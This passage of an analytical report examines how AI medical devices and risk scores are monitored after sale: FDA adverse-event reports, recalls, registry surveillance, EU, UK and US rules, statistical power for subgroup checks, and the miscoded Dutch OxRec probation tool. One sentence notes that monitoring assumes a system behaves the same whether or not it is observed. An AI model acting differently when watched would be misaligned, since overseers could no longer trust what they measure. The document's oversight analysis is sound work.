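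The reports also lack much of the information an investigator would need. All 943 lack the location of the event, 32% lack its date (compared with 22% for medical devices in general), and 30% lack the reporter's occupation (compared with 13%). The missing location matters especially for AI, because the same model can work well in one hospital and badly in another. Manufacturers sometimes tried and failed to get the missing information. In one case, the user of a glucose monitor refused to go through the problem with the company's staff.

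Earlier analyses ran into the same difficulty. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) reviewed 429 reports on devices that use AI. The AI might have played a part in 108 of them (25%), and another 148 (34%) contained too little information to tell. The share in which AI was a possible factor could therefore be anywhere from 25% to 60%.

*From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites another analysis, of 266 reports, in which 16% described actual harm and 4% near misses. More than two thirds of the reports involved mammography equipment. The most common problem was capturing the data the algorithm needed, for example when a scan stopped halfway and the patient had to have another X-ray. Mistakes in using the devices accounted for only 7% of the reports, but were about four times as likely to lead to harm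 as faults in the devices.

MAUDE has therefore caught real problems, some of which involve the algorithm. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) describes a report that prenatal ultrasound software was mislabelling parts of the fetus. At least 16 other reports said that heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. The manufacturer, Medtronic, reviewed all 16 episodes and concluded that its device had missed only one. Medtronic could check them because a specialist can reread a heart trace and settle whether the device was wrong, which nobody can do with a single risk score.

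### Why a count is not a rate

The number of reports about a device depends on three things:

reports = uses × problems per use × share of problems that someone reports.

MAUDE records only the left-hand side. An overseer who wants to know whether a device is safe needs the middle term on the right, and cannot work it out without knowing the other two. Here are two invented devices:

| | Device A | Device B |
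|---|---|---|
| Reports | 300 | 2 |
| Uses | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| Reports per 1,000 uses | 0.3 | 1 |
| Share of problems reported | 100% | 10% |
| Problems per 1,000 uses | 0.3 | 10 |

Device A has 150 times as many reports as device B, but a patient is about 33 times as likely to have a problem with device B. Babic and colleagues warn against concluding that the microbe system and the glucose monitor are bad products, because their manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting. Many of the glucose monitor's reports also involve user mistakes, such as testing with an expired strip. A platform that lets hospital staff monitor patients remotely had only two reports, but both were of failures to send emergency alerts, which could kill someone if they happened again.

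A sudden rise in reports is just as hard to interpret. The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The FDA received eight reports about it in the roughly three years it was on sale before its manufacturer added AI in 2021. By late 2025 the FDA had received at least 100 more, or roughly nine times as many a year. At least ten of the later reports described injuries, and two patients who had strokes are suing.

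The AI may have made the system worse, as the lawsuits allege. But more surgeons may also have been using it, or publicity may have prompted more reports, and the FDA sometimes receives several reports about one incident. The company that now owns TruDi told Reuters that the reports show only that the system was in use when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links the system or its AI to the injuries. The reports give good reason to investigate, but nobody can settle the question from MAUDE because it does not record how many operations used TruDi before and after the change.

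### The error that nobody has to report

A malfunction is reportable if the device fails to perform as intended in a way that could contribute to death or serious injury. A sepsis model might give a patient a 12% risk when the right figure is 18%. If the patient then develops sepsis, the software has still run normally, so the nurse has no malfunction to report.

A hospital that compared many scores with outcomes, as in Babic and colleagues' example of 100 patients who all receive a prediction of 80%, could describe the result in a voluntary report. But the form has fields for the date of the event and whether it was a malfunction, an injury or a death, and a gap between predicted and observed rates fits none of them. An analyst who searched MAUDE by type of event would probably never find the report. Researchers discovered the poor performance of the first Epic Sepsis Model by comparing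 its scores with patients' records rather than by collecting incident reports.

Other failures go unreported because they don't look like incidents. Babic and colleagues imagine triage software that doctors find useless. The doctors stop looking at it but have no reason to tell the manufacturer, which then has nothing to report to the FDA. Likewise, a model that works well for the average patient but badly for one ethnic group may never produce a case that anyone recognises as a malfunction.

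MAUDE also lacks reports of miscalibration partly because of the kinds of devices on the market. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* counts 1,614 entries on the FDA's list of AI devices. Nearly a quarter of them are scanners and other imaging systems, in which the AI typically reduces noise or positions the patient and gives no separate diagnosis that could be miscalibrated. The lack of reports therefore does not show whether risk scores are well calibrated.

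Babic and colleagues propose keeping MAUDE and adding a report that manufacturers would file every three months, whether or not an incident had occurred. Manufacturers would tell the FDA about any substantial change in the training data or in the conditions in which hospitals use the device. They would also test whether similar patients receive similar results and report how performance differs between groups of patients.

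This would help with changes that the manufacturer knows about. As Babic and colleagues concede, the mix of patients can also change without the manufacturer noticing. For a risk score, a quarterly report would be more useful if it gave the number of patients in each band of predicted risk and the number of them who had the event. A line reading "80%, 100 patients, 30 events" would show that the score had overestimated risk for that group, which no individual report can show.

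### Recalls without a warning

A recall shows that a manufacturer or regulator considered a problem serious enough to act on. It can be a software correction or removal from the market. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 AI devices the FDA authorised between 1995 and August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%). Half of these recalls came within 458 days of authorisation.

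The researchers then looked for earlier or later signs of trouble with each device. They searched MAUDE and the safety notices manufacturers issued in 18 European countries when correcting a device.

| Where the device appeared | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Neither source | 826 | 22 (2.7%) |
| MAUDE only | 36 | 6 (17%) |
| European notices only | 25 | 7 (28%) |
| Both | 16 | 8 (50%) |

Of the 77 devices with at least one report or notice, 21 (27%) were recalled, about ten times the rate for the rest. But 22 of the 43 recalled devices had no matching report or notice in either source, and 29 had none in MAUDE. Used together as a test for devices that need a recall, the two sources would have caught just under half of the recalled devices.

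This figure could be too pessimistic, because Ren and colleagues matched records by the names of devices and manufacturers, which are unreliable for matching. A patient may give the company's name but not the product's, products get new names, and companies are bought and sold. TruDi, for example, has belonged to two groups since 2021. The search may therefore have missed reports on some of the 22 devices. A manufacturer may also have found a fault through its own tests or through complaints it did not have to report to the FDA. In that case, a recall without a report would be a success, because the company acted before anyone was hurt.

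In another respect, the figure overstates what the records caught. Ren and colleagues counted every report and notice up to August 2024, whether it came before or after the recall. A European notice announces that the manufacturer is correcting something, so it may result from the same decision as the American recall. The number of recalls preceded by a report or notice could be well below 21. The comparison also starts from recalled devices, so a predictor whose errors nobody has discovered counts among the 860 devices without a recall.

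This last problem may explain why manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of the devices that combine software with equipment, but only 2.1% of those that consist of software alone. Software failures may be harder to see, or software may be safer because it cannot overheat or break a patient's skin. The recall figures are consistent with either explanation.

The reasons for the recalls are uncertain too. Ren and colleagues write that problems with how people used the devices most often triggered recalls. But they took their categories from the reports and notices, which existed for only 21 of the 43 recalled devices they counted, and 12 of those 21 had an entry about use. According to MedTech Dive, an analysis of 950 AI devices in *JAMA Health Forum* found that the most common causes of recalls were errors in diagnosis or measurement. It counted 182 recalls of 60 devices, 43% of them within a year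 of authorisation. Its cut-off was only about three months later than Ren and colleagues', so the difference in the number of recalled devices probably comes mostly from how each team linked the records.

In both analyses, recalls were associated with a lack of clinical testing. In Ren and colleagues' data, manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of the devices that had no clinical performance study and 2.6% of those that had one. The difference was much smaller after adjustment for other characteristics. For a typical device with no reports against it, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost entirely. The data included only 43 recalls, too few to separate the effects of more than 30 characteristics with much precision.

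### A registry that counts every patient

A *registry* records every patient who has a certain treatment, including those who have no problems, so it contains the number of uses, which MAUDE lacks. In *active surveillance*, software regularly compares the outcome rates in a registry, without waiting for anyone to suspect a problem in a particular case.

The best example concerns a device with no AI in it. To open a blocked heart artery, doctors often pass a thin tube through an artery in the groin. Afterwards they can seal the hole with a small implant called a vascular closure device. Resnic, Majithia and colleagues (2017), in *Registry-Based Prospective, Active Surveillance of Medical-Device Safety*, used a national US registry to monitor one such implant, the Mynx, which doctors already suspected of causing more complications than competing devices.

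Majithia, Matheny and colleagues, in *Impact of early surveillance on safety signal identification*, explain how the comparison worked. Every three months, the registry sent new data to the monitoring software, which went through the same steps:

1. From 15 facts about each patient and procedure, such as age, diabetes and kidney function, estimate the chance that the patient would receive a Mynx.
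2. Pair each Mynx patient with a patient who had almost the same estimated chance but received another closure device within six months of the same date.
3. Compare the complication rates in the two groups.
4. Raise an alert if the confidence interval for the difference excludes zero, after widening it to allow for the repeated looks.

The first alerts came within 12 months. A total of 73,124 patients received a Mynx over the whole period, from January 2011 to September 2013. Of these, 1.2% had a complication such as serious bleeding, compared with 0.8% of the matched patients. The Mynx patients' risk was 1.59 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.42 to 1.78). They also needed blood transfusions more often (1.8% against 1.5%). Resnic and colleagues then repeated the comparison on 48,992 later patients and confirmed every alert.

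No doctor could have noticed this difference unaided. A doctor who implanted 200 Mynx devices a year would see two or three complications instead of one or two with another device. Each complication would also look like ordinary bad luck, because all closure devices sometimes fail. A miscalibrated predictor is hard to notice for the same reasons.

Majithia and colleagues then found that if monitoring had started in July 2009, when the registry began collecting data in its current form, the software would have raised the alert in the third quarter of 2010, a year earlier than in the original study. During that year, doctors implanted another 24,949 of the devices.

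The longer study estimated that a recall at the first alert might have avoided between 952 and 1,035 complications. That seems too many. Complication rates were 1.20% with Mynx and 0.73% in the comparison group. The difference of 0.47 percentage points comes to about 520 extra complications among all 109,857 Mynx patients, including those treated before the alert. The higher estimate is close to the total number of complications among Mynx patients treated after the alert, but some of those patients would have had complications with another device too. A recall would probably have avoided closer to 400.

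Reports of single events remain useful for learning how a device failed. Ahrari, Healy and colleagues (2023), in *Real-World Experience With the Angio-Seal Closure Device*, sorted a year of MAUDE reports on another closure device by how it had failed, what harm resulted and how doctors treated that harm. A manufacturer can learn from MAUDE reports which part came loose, a detail missing from a registry that records only "bleeding". The reports cannot show how often this happens.

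The Mynx study also had limits that would matter for AI. The registry did not record exactly where doctors punctured the artery, so the two groups may have differed in ways the matching could not correct. It recorded outcomes only until patients left hospital, which is long enough to catch most bleeding but too short to evaluate a model that predicts readmission within 30 days. The researchers monitored the Mynx because somebody already suspected it. They could use a registry to monitor every device in it, but only for the outcomes its designers chose to record.

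The method would need to change to work for risk scores. Doctors in the same hospital may choose different closure devices for similar patients, but a hospital usually buys one sepsis model and runs it on everyone. Comparing two models' patients would mean comparing two sets of hospitals, with different staff and different ways of diagnosing sepsis. A better approach would be to compare each model's predictions with the outcomes of the patients it scored. The registry would have to store every score, the treatment that followed and the outcome.

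The registry would also have to store the software version. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis of radiology AI devices in which 45% had received a version update, and note that records of updates are not properly linked to records of later problems. If a model gets worse after an update, a registry that lists only the product's name would average the results from before and after the change.

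When an AI makes claims that people can check, an overseer can create the missing data. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* considers software that would clear healthy patients' X-rays with no radiologist involved. It says that incident reports would probably be insufficient, because people so rarely file them, and suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the software called normal. Because the number of X-rays in the sample is known, the overseer can calculate an error rate.

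### The duty to monitor, as of December 2026

Surveillance after a device goes on sale matters more when there is little evidence from before. Lunde (2026) examined 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025 and found registered prospective trials for only 34. Just three devices had been studied for outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or readmission. Most manufacturers do not have to test an AI device on patients, because they can instead show that it resembles one already on the market.

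European law requires manufacturers to do more than wait for reports. *AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations* (Cuocolo, Bernardini and colleagues, 2025) explains that Article 83 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation requires the manufacturer of any device to actively and systematically collect data on the device's quality, performance and safety for as long as it is in use. Other articles require manufacturers to report and investigate serious incidents and to look for trends in less serious ones. Trend reporting is a form of aggregate monitoring, but it counts incidents, so it would not detect a risk score that is slightly too low. Article 83 is broad enough to cover calibration but does not mention it, and the regulation has no requirements specific to AI.

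Article 72 of the AI Act adds a duty specific to AI. Suppliers of high-risk systems must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. The Digital Omnibus delays this duty for medical devices until August 2028, and until then manufacturers have only the general duty under the older regulation.

The Act will also require hospitals to watch for unexpected behaviour, report incidents and keep the system's logs for at least six months. That is long enough to check a sepsis score, but a clinic that kept only the minimum would delete its predictions of ten-year heart disease risk more than nine years before it could check them.

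Cuocolo and colleagues asked 14 specialists to agree on what radiology departments need in practice. The panel recommended that suppliers publish each device's original accuracy with a margin of uncertainty, give hospitals access to pooled performance data, and review these data with them about every six to twelve months. It also wanted hospitals to collect data through a departmental system rather than rely on individual doctors to volunteer them. These recommendations are not binding. In a survey by the European Society of Radiology, only 29% of respondents who used AI devices said they were familiar with the rules on devices and their surveillance.

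Great Britain's own post-market regulations, in force since June 2025, require manufacturers to run a surveillance system for each device and to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days. In *Sharp focus*, Harvey (2026) writes that Britain, the EU and the United States all spent 2026 moving oversight of medical AI from approval towards real-world use. He thinks patients could benefit, but only if somebody enforces the monitoring and pays for it.

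In the United States, most of this work is still in draft or under consultation. The FDA published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their lives in January 2025. It covers plans for monitoring devices after sale to detect drift in their data (Solaiman 2025, *From Bench to Bedside*). The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, but the agency has made finishing it a top priority for the fiscal year that ends in September 2027 (Taylor 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

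In 2025 the FDA also invited comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. In August 2026 it issued a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI that covers monitoring after sale, among other topics (FDA, 2026). Neither document requires manufacturers to compare predictions with outcomes.

Reuters reports that in early 2025 the FDA lost about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in a unit whose work included testing whether AI devices got worse over time. A government spokesperson said the FDA still applies the same rigorous standards and continues to recruit AI experts.

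The most concrete step so far is an FDA contract, announced in November 2026 by the president of ECRI, an American patient safety nonprofit. ECRI is to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in real use. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI is looking for hospitals to help build the framework, which should measure how devices perform over time where clinicians use them. MAUDE lacks this kind of evidence. ECRI's president gave no timetable for the project and did not name participating hospitals or say how much the contract is worth. Separately, ECRI has extended its own network for reporting device problems to cover AI, and has received the first reports.

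## Which failures does aggregate monitoring miss?

Incomplete or misleading data can hide failures from an overseer. Inputs alone do not reveal concept drift, treatment can hide a wrong prediction, and a substitute outcome such as cost can make a biased score look accurate. Even an overseer with complete and prompt outcome data will miss some failures, because an average can stay normal while some cases go badly wrong. Aggregate monitoring also relies on the assumption that a system behaves the same way whether or not someone is observing it.

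### Two per cent of the patients

Suppose a predictor correctly gives every patient in a hospital a 10% risk of some complication. Then the true risk doubles to 20% for a group that makes up 2% of the patients, but the predictor still gives them 10%. The complication rate across all patients rises only to 0.98 × 10% + 0.02 × 20% = 10.2%.

A one-sided 5% test has an 80% chance of detecting a rise from p₀ to p₁ with about

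n = ([1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))] ÷ (p₁ − p₀))²

patients. These are the results for a hospital with 1,000 patients a month:

| What the overseer tests | Change to detect | Patients in the test | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients together | 10% to 10.2% | 140,000 | almost 12 years |
| The affected group | 10% to 20% | 70 | 3.5 months |
| 50 such groups, with a correction for 50 tests | 10% to 20% | 160 per group | 8 months |

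Without the correction, testing 50 groups at the 5% level produces an average of 2.5 false alarms per round. If the groups don't overlap, the chance of at least one is 92%. Testing each group at the 0.1% level keeps that chance at 5% or less. It lengthens the wait from three and a half months to eight, which still seems short compared with 12 years.

Dolin and colleagues recommend methods that instead limit the expected share of alarms that are false. One of these, e-BH, works with the betting tests described earlier. With one bettor for each of 50 groups and a 5% limit, e-BH raises alarms for k groups once their bettors each hold at least £1,000/k. If only one group is failing, its bettor has to reach £1,000, but if ten groups fail together, £100 each is enough.

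Many subgroups are too small to evaluate reliably. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) compared how well two kinds of model ranked patients within subgroups, and only 57 of 156 subgroups had enough patients for an adequate test. The subgroup with the largest estimate also had substantial uncertainty, so an overseer who investigates whichever group looks worst may be responding to random variation.

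A test that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) tested a fairness audit on synthetic patients. The researchers point out that a clean result may mean that no group is worse off, that the audit examined the wrong variables, or that the group was too small, and that the printed output looks the same in all three cases. The part of the audit that looks for the cause of a disparity was right in all 144 controlled cases. Given the wrong variables, it missed all 48 cases in which the model was the cause, and gave no sign of having failed. The researchers also ran a CUSUM chart on the differences between groups. Its false alarms and missed shifts depended far more on which simulated patients they drew than on the disease, so an alarm limit tuned in one hospital may not suit another.

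An auditor can remove some of the ambiguity by printing, next to every clean result, the smallest difference the test could reliably have detected. By the formula above, a test on a group of 30 would reliably detect a rise from 10% only if the rate reached at least about 26%. The test also covers only groups that somebody thought to record. According to Dolin and colleagues, finding the subgroup most affected by a drop in performance is an open problem.

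### Wrong from the first day

Dutch probation officers advise prosecutors and judges on suspects and offenders. From 2018 their software included OxRec, an Oxford University formula that uses 13 facts about a person, such as age and drug use, to estimate their chance of reoffending within two years. It was used in about 44,000 cases a year, according to DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026).

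The Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security (2026), in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"), reports three programming faults, all present since the launch. The programmers had swapped the formulas for detainees and everyone else, so detainees' scores were too low and other people's were too high. The software also treated anyone detained for less than six months as not detained, which by chance gave those people the right formula because of the swap. Finally, it used a weight of 0.512 for drug problems instead of the published 0.571.

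The inspectorate then ran every possible combination of inputs through both the installed version of the calculation and the intended one. The comparison also covered flaws in the method, such as the omission of severe mental illness. The last two rows below follow from the others.

| | Any reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Scores that were too low | 75% | 58% |
| Average error of those scores | 4.9 points | 1.0 point |
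| Average error of the scores that were too high | 6.2 points | 0.8 points |
| Average error, ignoring direction | 5.2 points | 0.9 points |
| Error left after high and low cancel out | 2.1 points | 0.2 points |

Because the errors offset one another, comparing the average prediction with the overall reoffending rate would have shown less than half of the typical error for reoffending of any kind, and about a quarter for violent reoffending. The mix of real clients may differ from that in the simulation, but errors would still offset one another in any population that includes both detainees and others.

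The inspectorate compared the software with the correct formula and estimates that about 21% of the scores for any reoffending fell in the wrong risk category, two thirds of them too low. It did not check whether people went on to reoffend, so its finding differs from the DutchNews.nl report that the system gets it wrong 20% of the time.

A chart designed to detect change would never have raised an alarm, because nothing changed. The probation services had no clear arrangements for validating the tool periodically, so the case does not show that good monitoring would have failed. Checking calibration separately for detainees would probably have worked. If 40% of detainees with a predicted risk of 35% reoffended, a sample of about 570 of them would be enough to show the discrepancy, after a two-year wait for the outcomes.

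Checking the software against hand calculations would have been much quicker. Anyone can work out what a published formula should give for an invented person, and typing a few such cases into the software in 2018 would have exposed the swap before the tool scored anybody. The inspectorate recommends this check after every change to the software. Nobody can work through a neural network by hand, but the tester can store a set of reference patients with the scores that the approved version gave them, and rerun them at each new site and after each update.

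Such a test shows only that the software computes the intended model. It would not have revealed that the Dutch services defined 11 of the 13 inputs differently from the original study, for instance by counting volunteering and childcare as work. It also would not have revealed that OxRec ranked people less well in the Netherlands (AUC 0.68) than in Sweden (0.75). Seena Fazel, one of the developers, told NL Times (2026) that the faulty predictions came from the local software, which the original developers had no part in. He also disputed that the tool "relies" on old Swedish data.

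A model can be consistently bad even without a programming fault. Suppose the predictor has given patients a 12% risk since installation, while 18% of them develop sepsis. If the hospital uses the first year as its baseline, the baseline is 18% and the chart stays flat indefinitely. A test against the predicted 12% needs about 200 patients to detect the error. The AUC has no predicted value to compare it with, so an overseer has to set a minimum before launch and test the predictor against it without showing clinicians the predictions.

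### A baseline that follows the decline

Now suppose the 12% was right at first, but the true rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a month until it reaches 18% after five years. The hospital scores 1,000 such patients a month and uses Shewhart's limits, which lie about three percentage points either side of the baseline. If the baseline stays at 12%, the chart typically raises an alarm after about a year and a half.

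If the hospital instead resets the baseline every month to the average of the previous twelve, the current rate will average only about 0.65 points above that baseline, however long the decline lasts. An alarm will then take roughly eight years to trigger.

Hospitals have reasons to update a baseline, such as a new ward or a change in how doctors record a diagnosis. The simplest safeguard is to keep the launch baseline on the chart as a second line, so anyone can see how far the current baseline has moved from it.

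### No disasters in 3,000 cases

A clean record is weak evidence about harm that is rare and severe. If a disaster has probability π in each case, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − π)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* writes as

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After n cases without a disaster, the 95% upper confidence limit on the disaster rate is close to 3/n when n is large (the "rule of three"). After 3,000 such cases, the limit is about one in 1,000, because a predictor that causes a disaster once in 1,000 cases has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 without one. Lowering the limit to one in 100,000 takes 300,000 cases without a disaster.

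*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug safety specialists use the rule, and notes that it also applies within subgroups. A hospital that has used a predictor on 60 pregnant patients without harm can therefore exclude only harm rates above about 5% for such patients. This is an upper limit, and the true rate may be much lower or even zero.

All this assumes that people would recognise that the predictor caused the disaster. Usually they would not, because some patients die of sepsis however good the software is. If one patient in 1,000 would die anyway and a fault doubles that rate, detecting the increase takes about 8,000 patients, according to the formula used for small groups.

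When harm is this severe, it is better to review cases one at a time. About 16 of those 8,000 patients would die, few enough for a reviewer to search each file for a blood test that never reached the model or an alert that the software never sent.

### One fault in every hospital

When hundreds of hospitals run the same product, a faulty update harms patients in all of them at once, but each hospital has to collect its own evidence of the fault. Epic's sepsis model, for example, is used in 731 hospitals. Suppose an update makes a model used that widely predict a 12% risk of sepsis for patients whose true risk is 18%. If each hospital sees five such patients a week and its monitor needs 200 to detect the error, detection will take 40 weeks. By then the hospitals will have scored about 146,000 of these patients, and almost 8,800 more will have developed sepsis than the model predicted.

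Pooling data from all the hospitals makes detection much faster, because the first day's patients would be enough once their outcomes were known. Each hospital would still need its own charts to catch local faults.

The other reply is a staged rollout. If ten hospitals installed the update first, they would collect 200 of these patients in four weeks, with about 12 unpredicted cases of sepsis instead of 8,800. This works for sepsis because it appears within days, but it would be useless for a ten-year forecast of heart disease. The ten volunteers also may not resemble the other 721 hospitals.

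A fault of this kind occurred in software that Braemar, a subsidiary of Philips, runs in the United States to process heart recordings from devices patients wear at home. FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Monitoring Service Application (MSA)* (2024) records that an analysis step was switched off from July 2022 to July 2024. As a result, some recordings never reached the technicians who decide what to report to a patient's doctor. FDA's *Outpatient Telemetry Correction* adds that these included dangerous rhythms the algorithm had correctly detected, and that the agency knows of 109 reported injuries and two reported deaths related to the fault.

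The recall record lists one copy of the software, 41,282 customers and a quantity of about 130,000. If that quantity means patients, the average customer had about three, and no doctor could have noticed a missing report from so few. Philips had everyone's data in one place, so a daily count of recordings sent to technicians might have shown a drop in July 2022, depending on how large a share went missing. The company says it identified the problem itself and describes it as a software configuration issue. A change of settings can do as much damage as a new model, so staged rollouts have to cover settings too.

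### One absurd score

Feng and colleagues distinguish sustained errors from isolated ones that affect a single observation. Most of the methods described so far are meant to detect sustained errors. Suppose a laboratory value in the wrong unit makes a predictor give a 1% risk to a patient who should have been given 90%, and the patient has the event. Across 10,000 patients, this error raises the average Brier score by 0.0001. On the risk-adjusted CUSUM chart of Steiner and colleagues, the event adds 0.68 to a running sum that signals an alarm at 4.5, and even a predicted risk of zero would have added only 0.69. The chart therefore responds to this error in much the same way as to a sound low-risk prediction for a patient who happens to have the event.

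Feng and colleagues suggest using Shewhart charts and other outlier detection methods to catch isolated errors. These methods flag a single strange value, such as an impossible potassium level, before anyone averages it with the rest.

Reviewing a random sample of cases can easily miss rare failures. If five of 10,000 scores are absurd and reviewers read 300 files, they have a 14% chance of drawing at least one of the five. They would do better to choose files in which a very low score preceded the event, or in which the predictor's score differed sharply from a simple clinical score.

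Another check needs no outcomes at all. Babic and colleagues want similar patients to get similar scores, a property they call algorithmic stability. In mathematical terms, the gap between two patients' scores should never exceed a fixed multiple of the distance between their records:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L × d(x, x′).

Their example is a skin cancer model that has learned to look for strong contrast between a mole and the skin around it, so it wrongly flags harmless moles on pale patients. Two patients who are alike in every medically relevant way get different answers, and comparing those answers reveals the fault. But somebody has to decide which differences are medically relevant, and the comparison won't catch a model that is wrong about both patients in the same way.

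### The person with the wrong score

All these replies make an overseer more likely to find a fault, but they do not help a person who has already received a wrong score. Telling that person that the scores are right on average is not an adequate response. The inspectorate itself warns that a good AUC and good calibration on past data do not guarantee a good prediction for a specific individual.

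Filling in an average for a missing variable is normal when estimating risk for a population, but it causes errors when the score concerns one person. The original OxRec formula includes whether a person has a migration background. The Dutch services left that variable out and gave everyone 30.75% of its weight, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners in the original data had such a background. In a population like the Swedish one, the average score would be about right, but every individual score would be wrong by the formula's own standard, because a person either has a migration background or doesn't. The inspectorate accepts that there can be good reasons to drop a variable, but says that the developers should then refit the whole formula.

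A defender of such scores can reply that no one has a true individual risk that a score could get wrong. A probation officer without the tool also judges people by comparing them with others, and often never learns who reoffended. If the score predicts better than the officer, refusing to use it would lead to more mistakes about individuals, though they would be less visible.

This is a good argument for using an accurate score, but it does not answer the complaint. Someone who has never been in prison but was scored with the prisoners' formula is objecting to a wrong calculation, not an imperfect forecast, and an official can settle that by redoing the calculation for that person. The person also depends on an officer being willing to question the score, but the inspectorate found an internal podcast in which the probation services told staff that their judgement without OxRec was no better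 than tossing a coin.

A complaint that a correctly calculated 40% should have been 35% is harder to resolve, because no single case can show which figure is right. But the person can reasonably ask whose records the figure came from and whether anyone has since checked it on people like them. An overseer who monitors the predictor by group can answer those questions.

Once someone finds a fault, the people it harmed are also owed a correction. Philips offered doctors the chance to have old recordings reprocessed for any patients they chose. The Dutch services paused OxRec in February 2026. The inspectorate did not investigate how far the scores had influenced the officers' advice or the courts, though it found OxRec estimates in 97 published rulings. According to DutchNews.nl, Jessica Westerik, the director of the largest service, told a television programme that she could not rule out that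 the tool had caused people to leave prison too early or receive longer sentences, but thought it very unlikely. Rerunning the old cases with the correct formula would show whose risk category changed.
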